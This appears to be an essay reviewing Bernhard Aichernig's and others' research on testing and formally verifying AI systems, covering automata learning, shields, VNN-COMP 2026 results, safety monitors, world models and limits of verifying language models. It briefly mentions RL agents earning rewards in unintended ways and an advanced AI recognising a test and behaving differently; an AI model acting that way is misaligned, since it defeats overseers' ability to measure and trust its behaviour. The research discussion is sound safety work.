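A port is a favourable case because, unlike software written from scratch, it has an older program that shows what it should do. That program plays much the same role as the first version of the bridge controller.

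*From Observation to Explanation* (2026) examines how long AI-written code in open-source projects lasts before someone replaces it. Code that people wrote with an AI pair programmer was substantially more stable than code people wrote alone, but autonomous agents produced code with structural defects.

The prompt counts from 2024 are now only of historical interest, but the conclusion about readable tests and specifications has become more important. At Bun's pace of almost 50,000 lines a day, one supervisor cannot read everything closely. Matching errors in code and tests also remain a concern. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of bug fixes by LLMs, runs each generated test on a version that human developers have corrected, because a test may match the model's own wrong repair.

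Aichernig has since worked on a way to keep the specification independent of the LLM that writes the code. Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund (2026), in *AI Assisted Programming (AISoLA 2025 Track Introduction)*, summarise a talk on it by Cheng Wang, Florian Lorber, Muškardin and Aichernig. Their method starts from a finite-state machine, translates it into plain language and has an LLM write a program from the description. AALpy then learns a model of the program's behaviour. Comparing this model with the original machine gives a similarity score, and any counterexample can go back to the LLM for repair. First experiments with four LLMs found differences in accuracy and robustness. The method avoids producing the same error in both the specification and the code, but it needs a specification small enough to write as a finite-state machine, and the learning algorithm can still miss a rare fault.

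The original reason for testing refinements was that people find the proofs hard. That reason is also somewhat weaker now that *Event-B Agent* (2026) uses LLMs to plan refinements in Event-B and repair the proofs.

### What a passed test suite can show

The team ran each test in the Mario study ten times. By the same calculation as for the oven, ten passes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that situation is below 26%. The team saw the effect of chance when the simple suite found a failure that the interval suite missed, although the interval suite contains the same test.

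More repetitions give a tighter limit on the failure rate, but only for the situation tested, and boundary states are chosen because they are unusually dangerous. Passing the tests is good evidence that an agent can handle the listed dangers. The tests also allow a fair comparison between two agents, or between versions of one agent before and after repair. They don't give an overall failure rate, and no number of repetitions would have revealed the place on level 3 where the repaired agents kept failing.

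The result also depends on what counts as a pass. One of ChatGPT's tests for the bridge controller checks that the number of cars stays within the limit when another car tries to enter. The program passed all 100 random cases. The cases used different limits, but the island was always full at the start, so a controller that never let a car onto the island would also have passed.

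## How does his position compare with other views on verifying AI?

Proofs about AI systems cover only what someone has written down. A controller that never lets a car onto the island could be proved never to exceed the island's limit, just as it passes ChatGPT's test, because the island would always be empty. Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. Some try to prove properties of neural networks directly. Others want quantitative guarantees for whole AI systems, based on a mathematical model of the world. Sceptics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for such guarantees to mean much. Aichernig doesn't take a side between the last two groups in his papers, so his position in that dispute can only be inferred.

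### What network verification can prove today

A typical task consists of a trained image classifier, an image x and a small number ε. The verifier has to either prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, or find one such image for which the answer changes.

The leading tools work with bounds on what neurons can output. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). A verifier must prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that looks at them separately can conclude only that the sum is at most 2. It therefore splits the problem into two cases. The second neuron outputs 0 when x is at least 0, and the first outputs 0 when x is at most 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases and the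 property holds for every x. In a larger network, though, each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive may force another split, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Much of the research goes into tighter bounds that make most of the splits unnecessary.

In 2022, *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* gave poor scaling as the main objection to these methods. That judgement needs slight revision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

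Most of the networks were small, however. Almost a third of the tasks involved text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The competition's two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The largest network had 138 million parameters but accounted for just 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel.

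Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, also ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 5% of them. One classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 66%. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

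### Should engineers verify the network, the system or a model?

Some researchers extend a proof to a network's surroundings by building those surroundings into the network. The cersyve benchmark merges a controller, the system's equations of motion and the safety constraints into a single network. The verifier must then prove safety for every state in a bounded region. Its nine control tasks have between two and six state variables, far fewer than a street scene would need. The proof also depends on the equations of motion being correct.

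Even without any surroundings, a proof about a network's weights is a proof about a very close model of the running program rather than the program itself, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round. Under the competition's earlier rules, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it with a counterexample that was valid only within a rounding tolerance, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules for 2026.

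Aichernig and Havelund cite *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which recommends that engineers analyse and test the whole system before examining its AI components in detail. Some component errors don't make the system unsafe, such as when a car mistakes a van for a lorry but still brakes correctly.

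Könighofer points out in Baustädter's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a TU Graz article, that engineers who use a shield don't have to verify the learned component at all. But the calculation soon reaches its limits as the modelled world grows. In the article's example, a drone's control system has to deal with billions of states even on a small, clearly defined course.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes another route in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A program analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers, then produced Python code that does the same. Tegmark's team proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds all numbers correctly. This resembles Aichernig's work on extracting automata from recurrent networks and has the same gap, since the proof covers the code, not the network. Anyone who keeps using the network still has to show that it agrees with the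 code, but this step is unnecessary if the code is run instead.

Aichernig and his co-authors mostly check learned models and test whole systems. They objected to network verification because of scale, which is no reason to avoid proofs for a network that is small enough. The strongest argument for learned models is that they help find errors, and other researchers' results support it. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines automata learning with model checking while the learning is still under way. This found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling or extracting an automaton before checking it. A loop in the learned automaton often revealed a family of errors.

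### Where do the model and the specification come from?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, are concerned with systems that might become more intelligent than people. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

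A shield built on a learned MDP has the same structure on a small scale. The MDP is the world model, "don't fall into a pit" is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. This comparison is an inference, and it fails in an important respect, because Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A learned model errs in the other direction because it leaves out dangers that nobody has observed. Treating untried actions as unsafe, as Tappler and colleagues suggest for a finished shield, partly corrects this.

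Andrew Dickson doubts that adequate world models are possible in the near term. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that it was free of certain internal faults. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

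Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and Dickson considers this close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove a new DNA sequence harmless to people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology."

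A reader replied that Dickson's essay criticises a much bigger goal than the one under discussion. The proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for pathogens already listed, but not for unknown ones. Dickson also writes that advocates mostly want to guarantee failure rates of zero, whereas the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allows probabilities. His main objection still holds after both corrections, because a limit on the probability of harm depends on the accuracy of the world model as much as a proof does.

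Specifications can also be hard to write. Bensalem and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to set a maximum error rate for detecting objects in images. But for an agent trained by RL, engineers have to translate their safety requirements into rewards, and the agent may earn those rewards in unintended ways. Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker (2023) report in *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems* that researchers at a 2023 meeting in Japan thought traffic rules were suitable for formal specification, but that some concepts, such as human rights, might never be testable.

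Aichernig's research addresses the lack of models much more than the difficulty of writing specifications. Automata learning can supply a missing model, but the specifications in his experiments are short and uncontroversial: Mario must not lose a life, and the bridge must not carry too many cars. The experiments show that some environments can be modelled from data, but they do not resolve Dickson's doubts about viruses or societies.

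### Is statistical evidence enough?

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe, from a "probabilistic" view, which they favour. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. They aim instead to show that P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, meaning that the error rate is at most ε with a confidence of more than 1 − δ. The error rate weights each possible input by how often it occurs in real use.

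To get this guarantee, they propose a monitor that runs alongside the network. It groups the network's past decisions by similarity, draws a box around each group, and marks each box as good or bad. The monitor accepts new decisions that fall into a good box and rejects those that fall into a bad one. One calculation limits the error rate within each box, and another estimates how often future inputs will fall into known boxes. They leave combining the two for future work, so the guarantee is only partly established. A monitor can also become safer by being less useful, since one that rejected everything would be perfectly safe.

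Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can provide numbers. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. With 95% confidence, however, the test shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles. If the true rate were exactly one per million miles, the car would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing the test without needing help.

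Their main worry, though, is that conditions change after the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. Attackers look for inputs that the testers never tried, which is also why Hasuo and colleagues say that testing cannot provide guarantees. An advanced AI system might even recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. More tests of the same kind would not solve these problems. Tegmark would even ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, much as countries ban the sale of drugs without them.

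Bernhard Steffen of TU Dortmund, who helped make automata learning practical for testing, is more willing to accept probabilistic results. In *Let's Talk AI with Bernhard Steffen* (Steffen and Steffen), he says that statistical model checking works even for larger neural networks, where all other techniques fail. Its answers hold only with a certain probability, which seems natural to him for something learned by statistical methods.

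Aichernig's 2020 call for guarantees sounds closer to the position of Dalrymple and colleagues, but his experiments are closer to that of Bensalem and colleagues. The experiments match it only partly, because the Mario tests give no overall error rate. Search-based testing can measure how often an agent fails when it meets a certain pit, but an overall rate also depends on how often the agent meets that pit, which only observation of real use can show. If an agent failed in 10% of its encounters with the pit and met it in one run out of a thousand, the pit would cause a failure in one run out of ten thousand.

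### What do AI-written proofs change?

Language models can now write formal proofs that a computer checks. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it. This work has reached substantial software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) is about LLM-driven theorem proving for seL4, the core of an operating system.

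A proof about the bridge controller covers every possible number of cars, while a test covers 100 random cases. The proof has to show that the simple version's total always equals a + b + c, the number of cars on the bridge and island in the detailed version. When a car enters from the mainland, (a + 1) + b + c = (a + b + c) + 1, so the simple version's total must also rise by one. When a car drives onto the island, (a − 1) + (b + 1) + c = a + b + c, so the total must stay the same. As AI takes over the work of such proofs, Aichernig and Havelund's reason for testing instead becomes weaker wherever the code is available and the specification is precise.

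Automata learning still has an advantage when the code is hidden or too varied to analyse. Steffen makes this point about web applications, where the learning algorithm can work with the user's clicks and entries and ignore the many kinds of code behind them.

The obstacle to verifying neural networks is the number of cases to check rather than the labour of writing proofs. AI has helped by writing a verifier, vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It came second in the VNN-COMP 2026 competition, solving 3,108 tasks with no incorrect results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition does not yet require a checkable proof when a tool declares a property true, so users have to trust the verifier's code. The organisers describe this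 requirement as a long-term goal.

Making proofs easier to produce does little to improve the accuracy of the model or the choice of specification. Dickson wrote in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but that there was much less evidence of it helping with modelling and specification.

### From small systems to language models

Aichernig's experiments concern communication protocols, controllers, games and small networks. Applying their lessons to general-purpose language models would be a large step. Automata learning needs a small set of abstract inputs, whereas a chatbot accepts any text. Someone would have to sort all possible conversations into a few categories, and the learned model would not capture differences within a category.

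Some researchers have tried to verify language models directly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, would choose the same next token (a word or part of a word) despite very slight changes to the numbers that represent its input. At one setting, the method succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin raised this to 54%, but some of the certificates were then wrong. The larger margin is thought sufficient because tests found no more errors, so its certificates still rest partly on testing. Each certificate also covers only one token, while a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds.

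Another option is to verify a small filter in front of the language model, such as the text classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026. One of them recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box containing many rewordings of the sentence. The proof does not cover the step from sentence to numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

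Könighofer's group is also combining shields with a language model, but Baustädter reports that this model is meant to explain the shield's decisions to users, and the shield does not check the model.

Steffen does not believe that anyone will ever control large language models sufficiently, and proposes checking their output: "Nobody verifies the programmer. It is the program that is verified." Aichernig's work on AI-written code follows the same principle. This approach suits programs, which engineers can test against a specification, much better than a chatbot's medical advice, for which nobody has a complete specification.
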